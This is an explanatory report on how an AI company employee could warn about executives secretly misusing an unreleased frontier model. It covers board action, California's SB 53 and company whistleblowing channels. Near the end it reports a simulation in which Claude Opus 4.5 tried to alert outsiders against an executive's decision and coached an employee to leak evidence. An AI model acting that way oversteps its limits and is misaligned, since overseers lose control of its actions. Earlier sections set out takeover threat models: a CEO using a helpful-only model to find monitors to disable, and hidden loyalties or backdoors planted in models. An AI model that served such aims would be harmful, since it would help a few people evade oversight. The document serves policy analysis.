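# Who could act on an AI employee's warning about leadership misuse of frontier models

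## The warning, its possible recipients and three tests for judging them

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, and California's legislators set the threshold at training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their employees often learn of dangers before outsiders do. Usually the danger lies in a product, such as a model that helps with cyberattacks. Warnings about leadership misuse are rarer. Leadership misuse means that executives or founders use the company's models for unauthorised ends, such as gaining political, financial or personal power. An employee who suspects it has to find somebody able to stop the people who run the company. Candidates include its board, regulators, courts and newspapers.

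### What a few insiders can do before release

Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, and until release that normally means only the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives some known periods of internal use before a public launch or announcement. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it publicly. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

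Staff can also use different versions of a model from the ones customers get. Before release, a developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds filters around it. Researchers inside the company often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because they need to see what the model can do without those restraints. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes further powers that some insiders have. They can rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to the company's code and to other AI systems, and let it launch training runs. Customers, who reach the model through a metered and logged interface, can do none of this.

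Outsiders have little chance of noticing misuse of an internal model, because users, researchers and competitors can't try it as they can a released product. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. Legislators in California and New York have required developers to report periodically on the risks of internal use, but the reports are summaries without the underlying test data, and no independent body verifies them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that the rules leave open which facts a company must disclose. Regulators need information to begin an inquiry, and until one begins, an employee who talks is one of the few ways they can get it.

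### How leaders could use a model to gain power

The fullest account of the threat is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It begins with the fact that even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and engineers, who can check a leader's power by refusing orders, stalling or leaking. Once AI systems can do their work, a leader can replace them with systems that obey only him. The same change could happen inside an AI company, where many researchers now need access to the best model to do their jobs. If models take over the research, a handful of executives could be the only people left with access.

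Forethought calls this second danger exclusive access. A small group would have abilities in hacking, persuasion or political strategy that nobody else could match. The three researchers expect companies to restrict their strongest models as the models become more dangerous. But they doubt the restrictions would bind chief executives, who could demand unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. Employees would find that hard to prevent.

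A third danger is a hidden loyalty, a model's trained tendency to secretly serve a particular person or group. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish it from the simpler backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a set phrase, and then does something harmful like writing insecure code. A model with a hidden loyalty needs no trigger and serves that person or group across many situations, adapting to avoid discovery. An attacker might use the same training method for both, and the difference lies in how capable the model is. If a disloyal model helps build its successor, it could pass the loyalty on, so a change to an in-house system might eventually reach systems the company sells to governments. Tests for hidden loyalties exist, but researchers are still developing them.

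The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) turns these ideas into a story. A chief executive consults a helpful-only model that keeps no record of their conversations. The model identifies the monitors he would have to disable and the databases and computers he would need. He already holds most of the permissions, and he gets the rest from a few compliant employees by telling them he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats. Within about a month, the company's next model secretly serves him. The government then sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but he no longer needs it.

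Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI systems do not seize control themselves. Those are guesses, and the story depends on four conditions: developers can give a model the goals they want, nobody can reliably check which goals it has, one company is far ahead of its rivals, and its chief executive wants power badly enough. The first two are hard to reconcile, as the story's author admits, because an executive who cannot check a model's goals cannot be sure that it is loyal to him either. The third does not hold in late 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writing in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

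That is a decent reason to doubt that one company could soon take over a country, but a weaker reason to dismiss smaller abuses. Someone who wants leverage over a few legislators needs only a capable model that will not refuse and a way to use it unobserved, not a large lead over rival companies.

Researchers disagree about who the most likely culprits are. The Forethought researchers think the greatest risk of hidden loyalties comes from the leaders of AI projects, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most probable attackers on a model's integrity and insiders moderately likely, though they single out executives for scrutiny. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), ranked AI companies below the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments and other states with large data centres. He argued that much of what a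 company would have to do to build the tools of an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He also thought ordinary corporate governance was unlikely to be enough, and suggested that companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

### The engineer's case

Suppose an infrastructure engineer at a frontier developer maintains the computers on which her colleagues run models. While tracing a shortage of chips, she finds a copy of an unreleased model that belongs to no project. Its settings show that it is the helpful-only version, that somebody has switched off conversation logging, and that only the accounts of the chief executive and two deputies can reach it. Usage meters show that these three accounts have run it almost daily for five weeks. She knows this much, and a colleague with the same permissions could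 confirm it.

Two storage folders attached to the copy are labeled with the surnames of a senator and of an official whose agency oversees the company. A crash report contains a fragment of a request about the official's debts. She infers from these clues that the executives are using the model to gain leverage over public officials. But she has not read a complete conversation, she knows of no threat to anyone, and she has no evidence that the model carries a hidden loyalty.

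The three executives might have an innocent explanation. They could be confidentially testing how well a helpful-only model can carry out influence operations. Developers do run such tests, and Delaney and colleagues cite some in Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview. The executives could also be preparing, in poor taste, for a meeting with lawmakers. The missing logs don't fit these explanations well, because a test is of little use without a record. But the company's lawyers could reply that stored conversations are a liability in a lawsuit.

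The engineer is accusing the people who run the company, so she can't hope, as she might with an ordinary safety complaint, that someone above her has no stake in the answer. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025), internal reports at OpenAI went through the legal department, which would also have to defend the company. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence an internal review. In the engineer's case they could also delete the copy, and with it most of what she found. Formal risk reports offer her little help. The template that Delaney and colleagues propose covers insiders and includes questions about how many people can use versions with reduced safeguards and whether the company logs all their interactions, but the company itself would fill it in.

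The law also complicates her position. Blackmail and bribery are crimes whatever tool the offender uses, but she only infers them. The private copy she knows about, which has no safeguards or logs, may break no law written for AI, unless it contradicts safety commitments that California's SB 53 obliges a large developer to keep. Forethought lists inserting hidden loyalties among the acts that may not be illegal. Prosecutors could try the general computer fraud statute, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests it against staff who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold.

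This affects her own safety as well as the chances of a prosecution. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, pointed out that California's general whistleblower statute protects only employees who report a violation of law. SB 53 later added some protection for certain AI employees who report certain dangers. An engineer who can prove only conduct that may be lawful cannot assume that either law protects her.

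### Who could receive the warning

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) divides recipients into three levels: people inside the organisation, government bodies, and the public, which includes the press and everyone else outside. An employee's choice of recipient affects whether her report is a protected disclosure, one for which the law forbids her employer to punish her. Legislators tend to give more protection to reports made to the first two levels. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2025, would cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger given inside the company or to the appropriate officials. Bullock and Arnold expected it to leave out disclosures to journalists and watchdog groups.

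Employees do not necessarily trust the levels that the law favours. In a survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but wished for something more structured. Another knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article has found that most whistleblowers come to the press only after raising the matter informally, usually more than once, and then trying an official channel. That order is sensible for a complaint about a product, but in the engineer's case the first informal question could alert the people she suspects.

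| Level | Recipient | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Board of directors | OpenAI's board in November 2023 |
| Company | Internal reporting channel | Anonymous hotlines at AI companies |
| Company | Nonprofit parent or trust | OpenAI Foundation; Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Government | State authorities | California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services |
| Government | European regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
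| Government | AI safety institutes | Britain's AI Security Institute; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Government | Legislature | US Congress |
| Government | Securities and consumer-protection agencies | Securities and Exchange Commission; Federal Trade Commission |
| Government | Courts | Judges who can issue interim orders |
| Public | Journalists and the wider public | Newspapers; open letters |

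### Authority, speed and technical understanding

Three tests apply to every recipient in the table: authority (whether the recipient can compel a change), speed (whether it can do so in time) and technical understanding (whether it can judge the claim). A recipient acting alone has to pass all three, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Two recipients might compensate for each other's weaknesses if they are willing to work together and one of them can act before the evidence is lost.

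In the engineer's case, authority means the power to make the company preserve its records, cut off the three accounts, admit an outside examiner or, at the extreme, remove the chief executive. A recipient with none of these powers could only ask the accused to act, and asking would reveal that somebody knows.

Someone has to secure the evidence almost at once, because the executives could erase the copy and its settings within hours of learning about the warning. The harm itself would take weeks. The executive in the AI Futures Project story needs about a month, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began to use it. Official investigations can take far longer. The US Labor Department's workplace safety agency spent nearly four years investigating a complaint from John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing, according to Wilson and colleagues. At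 that pace, even an agency with all the legal powers it needed would act too late to help the engineer.

A recipient without technical understanding can make two mistakes. It may treat the helpful-only copy as the scandal, and when the company truthfully replies that developers use such versions all the time, the engineer looks like a crank. Or it may accept the story of a confidential test and never ask why nobody kept a record. The recipient needs to know which records would settle the matter, such as the list of accounts with access, the history of changes to the logging setting and the records of computing time, though it need not be able to train a model. It also needs to know who besides the three executives could produce those records. It can hire people who know these things, but if it starts looking for them only when the warning arrives, the engineer may not be able to wait.

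## OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board of directors can vote to dismiss a chief executive without approval from a court or agency. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, after two of the company's most senior people had warned directors about him. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Much of the detail comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, brought against OpenAI and lost in May 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The insiders complained about Altman's honesty and his handling of the board, not about secret use of a model, as in the engineer's case. But this is still the best-documented case of a frontier developer's board acting on insiders' warnings about its chief executive.

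OpenAI's directors formally had unusual freedom. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm with capped returns for investors and left the nonprofit's board in control. By late 2023 that board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. McCauley testified that she had expected the structure to resist pressure from investors, but that it relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

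### What the insiders brought to the directors

Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several directors left the board. He then talked to the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

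Sutskever put together a 52-page memo and sent it only to those three. On its first page, he accused Altman of lying consistently and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He used a disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and he kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

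Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In September 2022, she had already written a list of complaints about constant panic and shifting priorities, and had apparently shared it with Altman himself (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Sutskever's memo later alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against her for her feedback. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

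One of Murati's complaints concerned safety. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal board that reviewed new models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

The outside directors had their own complaints about Altman. Fortune (2024) reported Toner's account that, after years of such behaviour, all four directors had concluded they couldn't believe what Altman told them. She said the conflict reached a crisis in October 2023, when she co-published a paper that was more favourable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's, and Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. Sutskever, who voted with Toner to remove Altman a few weeks later,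 testified that publishing the paper was close to obviously inappropriate for a director and that he had at one point supported removing her.

Much of the memo was secondhand. In it, Sutskever repeated stories from Murati about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. He named several people the directors might talk to, but he had not spoken to the ones the lawyers asked him about, and he said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. He no longer claimed to know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in dispute, had gone through the safety review. He said the episode had taught him how much firsthand knowledge matters.

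### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. On Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was being fired and that an announcement would follow shortly. The announcement said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

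Sutskever recalled a meeting that weekend at which the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. He also recalled a brief discussion on the Saturday or Sunday about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger, the other directors were more open to it, and practical obstacles ended the proposal.

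By Sunday the board was negotiating with Altman while looking for someone to replace him. He and Murati exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours that night. In one, he asked why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. In another, Murati reported that they had taken her through all their reasons and were convinced. She had started trying to bring him back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch whom she described to Altman as a "rando twitch guy", and issued a statement standing by their decision to remove Altman.

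On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire everyone at OpenAI to work under Altman. Field reports more than 750 signatures. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg, gives more than 700 out of about 770 staff. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had told Altman three days earlier that he was fired, signed too. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

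The three outside directors still held a majority of the four remaining seats, and no law required them to give way, but they agreed to Altman's return on Tuesday 21 November. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor as chair and the economist Larry Summers.

### The company's version and Altman's

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review of the affair and chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out, according to a post by OpenAI (2023). The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI did not publish their report but released a summary in March 2024. The summary is fairer to the old board than one might expect from a company that had just reinstated its chief executive.

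According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers found that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security. They also found that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, and that the directors acted within their broad discretion and did not foresee that they would destabilise the company. But they concluded that the directors had rushed the decision and did not warn key stakeholders, make a full inquiry or let Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

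The finding about safety can be reconciled with Murati's testimony, though the two seem to conflict. She described her concerns as completely about management, and a false statement about a safety check can destroy trust even if nobody thinks the product is unsafe. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell how the lawyers weighed her account. Taylor and Summers got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason for some caution, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

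Altman told the jury in 2026 that he was honest and trustworthy, and he disagreed with testimony to the contrary. He spoke of misunderstandings and criticised how the board had handled his removal. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." WilmerHale's findings support his complaint about the process, as does Sutskever, who called it rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

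### Why the decision did not hold

The board had the legal power it needed to dismiss the chief executive. WilmerHale accepted this, and David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. But a vote could not make the staff keep working or the main investor keep supporting the company. There are several explanations for why the dismissal collapsed, and some have better evidence than others.

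The most familiar explanation for the board's failure is its silence. The announcement gave no examples, so employees had to guess, and McCauley said that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to tell them there had been "an evil coup". In their letter, staff attacked the board's process. The directors did have reasons to give, since they had explained themselves to Murati in private, but it is less clear whether giving those reasons in public would have saved them. Much of their material came from Murati, who by Toner's account was "totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had influenced the decision. Publishing it would have exposed her, and Altman might have been able to rebut the secondhand parts.

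There is better evidence that the board botched the succession. It had picked Murati, but Toner testified that Murati didn't want the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, while Toner thought Murati's own support would do that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati, however, said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that she moved quickly once she saw that the decision could be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise. On either account, the directors dismissed a chief executive without knowing whether his replacement would defend the dismissal. They also misjudged the staff. Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

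Employees had a financial motive to want Altman back. OpenAI was arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy shares from staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged at the trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The company's valuation was by then roughly ten times higher, so that figure is a poor guide to what he stood to lose in 2023. Sutskever denied worrying about his own equity that weekend. The share sale probably played some part, but nobody has shown how many employees signed the letter because of it.

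Microsoft's part is easier to document. It had no seat on the board, but it had invested $13 billion (Fortune, 2024) and supplied computing power that OpenAI needed. Altman's texts describe him and Nadella together telling D'Angelo that a compromise he was working on was unacceptable. Murati wrote that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", and on Monday morning she told Microsoft's technology chief that the board was close to resigning. Most importantly, the job offer made the staff's threat easier to carry out, since anyone who left could keep doing the same work for the same boss.

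Murati, the interim chief executive, and Microsoft, the largest investor, probably mattered most. The board might have survived its vague announcement if both had backed it. With both against it, the directors' remaining option was to let the company lose most of its staff, which they were unwilling to do.

### Nathan Labenz and the director who had not used GPT-4

Nathan Labenz, who had much less standing, had taken a concern to the same board a year earlier. His start-up was an OpenAI customer, and he got early access to GPT-4 in August 2022 and asked to join the red team, a group of testers who try to make a model misbehave. His *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* describes about 30 participants, only half of them active, and little guidance from the company. He spent two months testing the model, 80 hours a week. The first version was helpful-only, meaning it had not been trained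 to refuse harmful requests. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. A later version, which OpenAI expected to refuse such requests, failed simple tests.

Labenz supported GPT-4's release but feared that its successors might be too dangerous. He asked his contacts whether the company had set conditions for release, but they wouldn't tell him. Friends in AI safety research suggested that he go to the board. The director he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, though she was confident she could get access if she wanted it. When she asked the OpenAI team, they told her he couldn't be trusted. She wrote back to thank him, mentioned his "indiscretions" and said she would handle the matter internally. OpenAI dropped him from the programme.

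The company's stated reason was that he had discussed the model with outsiders, which he admits. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a later podcast episode, he adds that OpenAI hinted it might reconsider the access of METR, an independent testing organisation, if METR worked with people the company didn't trust. He also concedes that the launch of ChatGPT a few weeks later, with a weaker model and better safeguards, showed that OpenAI had better answers than it had given him. The director may therefore have been right not to raise an alarm, but she reached that decision by asking the people he was complaining about, and she had not tried the model herself.

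Talking to outsiders is still risky. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's safety oversight committees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company had abruptly fired them, and that former colleagues were now afraid to work with outside experts as they used to. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

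### What a board would have to do for the engineer

The engineer has less standing than Sutskever but better evidence. The directors in 2023 had to defend a judgement about character based on many small incidents. She can point to a private copy of a model, three accounts and a logging setting that somebody switched off. A board could check this within a day, provided it doesn't ask the three executives or their staff whether she is reliable.

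Preserving the records has to come first, before anyone confronts the chief executive. A non-executive director could have outside lawyers and a technical examiner copy the access list, the settings and the usage meters, with help from the engineer's colleague. The board should then hear the chief executive's explanation, which OpenAI's directors never did with Altman in 2023. If the copy of the model is part of a confidential test, someone other than the three executives should be able to produce an approval for it.

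While it waits for the answer, the board could suspend the three accounts and leave the chief executive in his post. Staff are much less likely to threaten resignation over a suspended account than over the chief executive's removal. The suspension would also stop the suspected misuse, at least through that copy, and this is more urgent than deciding who should run the company.

If the evidence then justified dismissal, the directors would need a successor who had already agreed to take the job and defend the decision to the staff. They would also need a statement that gave the checked facts without revealing who found them. They would have to speak to the main investor before the chief executive did, or at least at the same time. Each extra conversation raises the chance of a leak, so the outside lawyers, the examiner and a willing successor should be in place before any warning arrives.

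The engineer probably can't find out whether her board has made such preparations, but she can learn which directors don't work for the company and perhaps whether any of them has ever used one of its unreleased models.

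## Anonymous reporting channels inside AI companies when the chief executive is accused

If the engineer doesn't know any director well enough to approach one, she can probably use an anonymous channel, usually a web form or telephone line for reporting wrongdoing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have one. Its drafters also considered what should happen when a report accuses a top executive or director.

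### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires some frontier developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous disclosures by covered employees, meaning those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The requirement applies to developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both this threshold and the law's threshold for computing power, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

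An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but her information must indicate either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's own transparency rules. The engineer would struggle to show a catastrophic risk, which must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Extortion also counts only if the model commits it without meaningful human oversight, and executives who type the requests themselves are presumably overseeing the model.

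An employee might find it easier to show a breach of the transparency rules. If her company's published frontier AI framework, which SB 53 obliges it to follow, promises to log all internal use of models without safeguards, she can report missing logs as a violation. Without a promise like this, she may have no right under SB 53 to use the channel.

After an employee files a report, the company must tell her every month how its investigation stands and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports it has received, and its responses, with its officers and directors. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share that report or its response with that person.

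Under the exception, the company doesn't have to show the chief executive a report about himself, but it isn't expressly forbidden to do so. A court might read a prohibition into the exception, since the legislature asked for a liberal construction of the act. The exception also covers only the people the reporter accuses. If the engineer named only the chief executive, his two deputies could receive her report as officers of the company, so she should name all three.

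### What the law leaves open

The legislature did not define a "reasonable" process. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* warned that this phrase, which was in an early draft of the bill, would let companies set up minimal or ineffective systems. The phrase stayed in the final law. LawAI points out that a company could put its in-house lawyers in charge of the channel, or even an executive who might be the subject of a report. In principle, in-house lawyers serve the company rather than its chief executive, but a lawyer who works under the chief executive may find it hard to act on that principle.

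SB 53 also does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If the company identifies the engineer and punishes her, the law might not protect her. LawAI notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. The engineer's observations about the model copy probably meet that standard, but her inference about blackmail might not. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation of the whistleblower rules, although an employee can also sue for damages.

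### Where a report goes at five companies

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the reporting policies of nine AI companies, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table shows the policies of the five best-known American developers in mid-2026, with some details from company documents and earlier surveys.

| Company | What it has published | Who receives a report | Separate route if the chief executive is named |
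|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Compliance team | None in the policy |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Responsible Scaling Officer | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Several channels in the code | Yes, by Google's own account |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Under a planned AI protocol: governance staff, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | None found |
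| xAI | No policy | Legal and HR departments, managers | None found |

OpenAI (2026) has the most detailed public policy. Its Compliance team runs an anonymous reporting service called the Integrity Line. The team aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Staff check for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator. The company says it cannot use the service's metadata to identify anonymous reporters.

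How an employee labels her complaint affects how OpenAI handles it. OpenAI investigates credible reports of misconduct and may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. An "AI safety concern" gets a review that OpenAI expressly does not consider a formal investigation, and Compliance can end that review by concluding that the right people have already made the decision. The employee would do better to report misconduct. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include bypassing access controls and using company resources for personal purposes, so she would not have to show any risk of catastrophe.

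But if she named the chief executive, she could not tell from the policy what would happen next. Investigators take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome, and a chief executive's only manager is the board. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the lack of a separate procedure for senior leaders as one of the policy's gaps. It also found no commitment to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

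The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave OpenAI ten out of ten for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. This may be because OpenAI, in its survey answers for the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), listed board members among the people who can receive reports. An employee who reads only the policy won't find that route. The scores are a rough guide, since OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication even though its policy describes it.

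Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, through a tool made by an outside firm, NAVEX. A report about that officer goes to Anthropic's president, who is also an executive. If the engineer worked there, she could suspect either of them. The Future of Life Institute gave the March 2026 version of the policy a score of zero for a separate executive channel.

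Meta's whistleblower policy is available to staff but not to the public. The company is also preparing a protocol for AI risks, under which every report would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer, apparently including any report about him. In a 2025 response, xAI said that its legal and HR departments and managers could receive reports, but it named no director or outside firm. In its June 2026 safety framework, xAI (2026) mentions "employee escalation" as one way of noticing incidents but does not explain how an employee would escalate a concern.

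OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that the staff who handle whistleblowing reports could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. If that is true, it is the most useful power any of these channels has, but outsiders have little evidence of whether or how often staff have used it. All nine companies in the 2026 index scored zero for measuring how well their channels work, for example by tracking delays, retaliation and the satisfaction of people who reported.

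### The campaign to publish the policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began a public campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 signatories joined it, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. AIWI's *AI Companies* calls for two levels of openness. A company reaches the first by publishing its full policy and the second by also publishing results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54% already published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

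AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name the company. Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025. OpenAI had published a three-page policy in October 2024, after a scandal over agreements that discouraged departing staff from criticising the company. It replaced that policy with a 13-page version in January 2026. By AIWI's preliminary count, the new version at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations.

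It is hard to tell how much of this the campaign achieved. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy before receiving the recommendations, and SB 53 had become law in the meantime. By July 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had no full public policy, and no company had reached the second level. Anthropic has come closest, by promising to monitor its system and informally sharing some usage information in a review with METR, the testing organisation.

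Staff may not trust a channel even when they can read the rules. One insider who answered AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said managers automatically learned when somebody took training on internal whistleblowing.

### When the facts identify the reporter

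A reporting service can hide the engineer's name, internet address and writing device, but the content of her report could still identify her, and OpenAI's assurance about metadata would not prevent that. Only she and one colleague are likely to have come across the private copy of the model. If an accused executive reads a description of it, he has two suspects, and the company's records of who inspected those computers during the chip shortage may leave him with one.

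LawAI expects that companies could identify many internal reporters, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, because that leaves fewer possible reporters. OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict the channel this way, which helps a little. OpenAI also promises staff in the European Union that it will not reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond authorised personnel without the reporter's consent, unless the law requires it. AIWI found no matching consent rule for staff elsewhere.

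Details make a report easier to check but also easier to trace to the person who sent it. The engineer could leave out the folders and the crash report, and ask only for a check of every internal model that runs without logging. Dozens of colleagues might have asked for that, and an honest check would still find the copy. But OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report, and a company-wide check would take longer and involve more people, so the executives might hear of it and delete the copy before it was found.

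A better-designed channel would partly spare her this choice. An outside operator could keep the original report and pass on only what an investigator needs. Hosting the web form outside the company gives little protection if the company's own staff still read every report. The operator could also send any accusation against an executive straight to directors who do not work for the company, without waiting for Compliance to decide whether the board should know. Those directors would need a budget for their own lawyers and technical examiner so that they would not have to ask the chief executive's staff for help. These measures would not make her anonymous to a chief executive who already knows that only two people could have seen the copy, but they would keep her report away from him while the directors secure the evidence.

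Some warnings might come from the company's own AI models, which may see files and messages that few employees read. In a simulation that Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 assisted a fictional Anthropic safety team and found that an upcoming model appeared to have failed a safety test. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), Claude emailed a simulated Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and would proceed. Claude said it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers and, when that failed, coached a junior employee to leak the evidence. Anthropic called this misaligned behaviour, and the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, worried about who would be accountable for it. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objected that researchers can build such scenarios to produce a chosen result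 and that Anthropic has an incentive to make its models look dangerous. His objection is a good reason not to predict from the simulation how often Claude would do this in a real office, but the simulation does show that an executive's refusal may not stop it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes giving internal models an approved reporting channel and training them to use it. It also acknowledges that the models could flood reviewers with false alarms and that a company could sabotage the channel. In the engineer's case, the executives control the copy, so a warning would have to come from a different model that monitors the company's computers.

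### The engineer files a report

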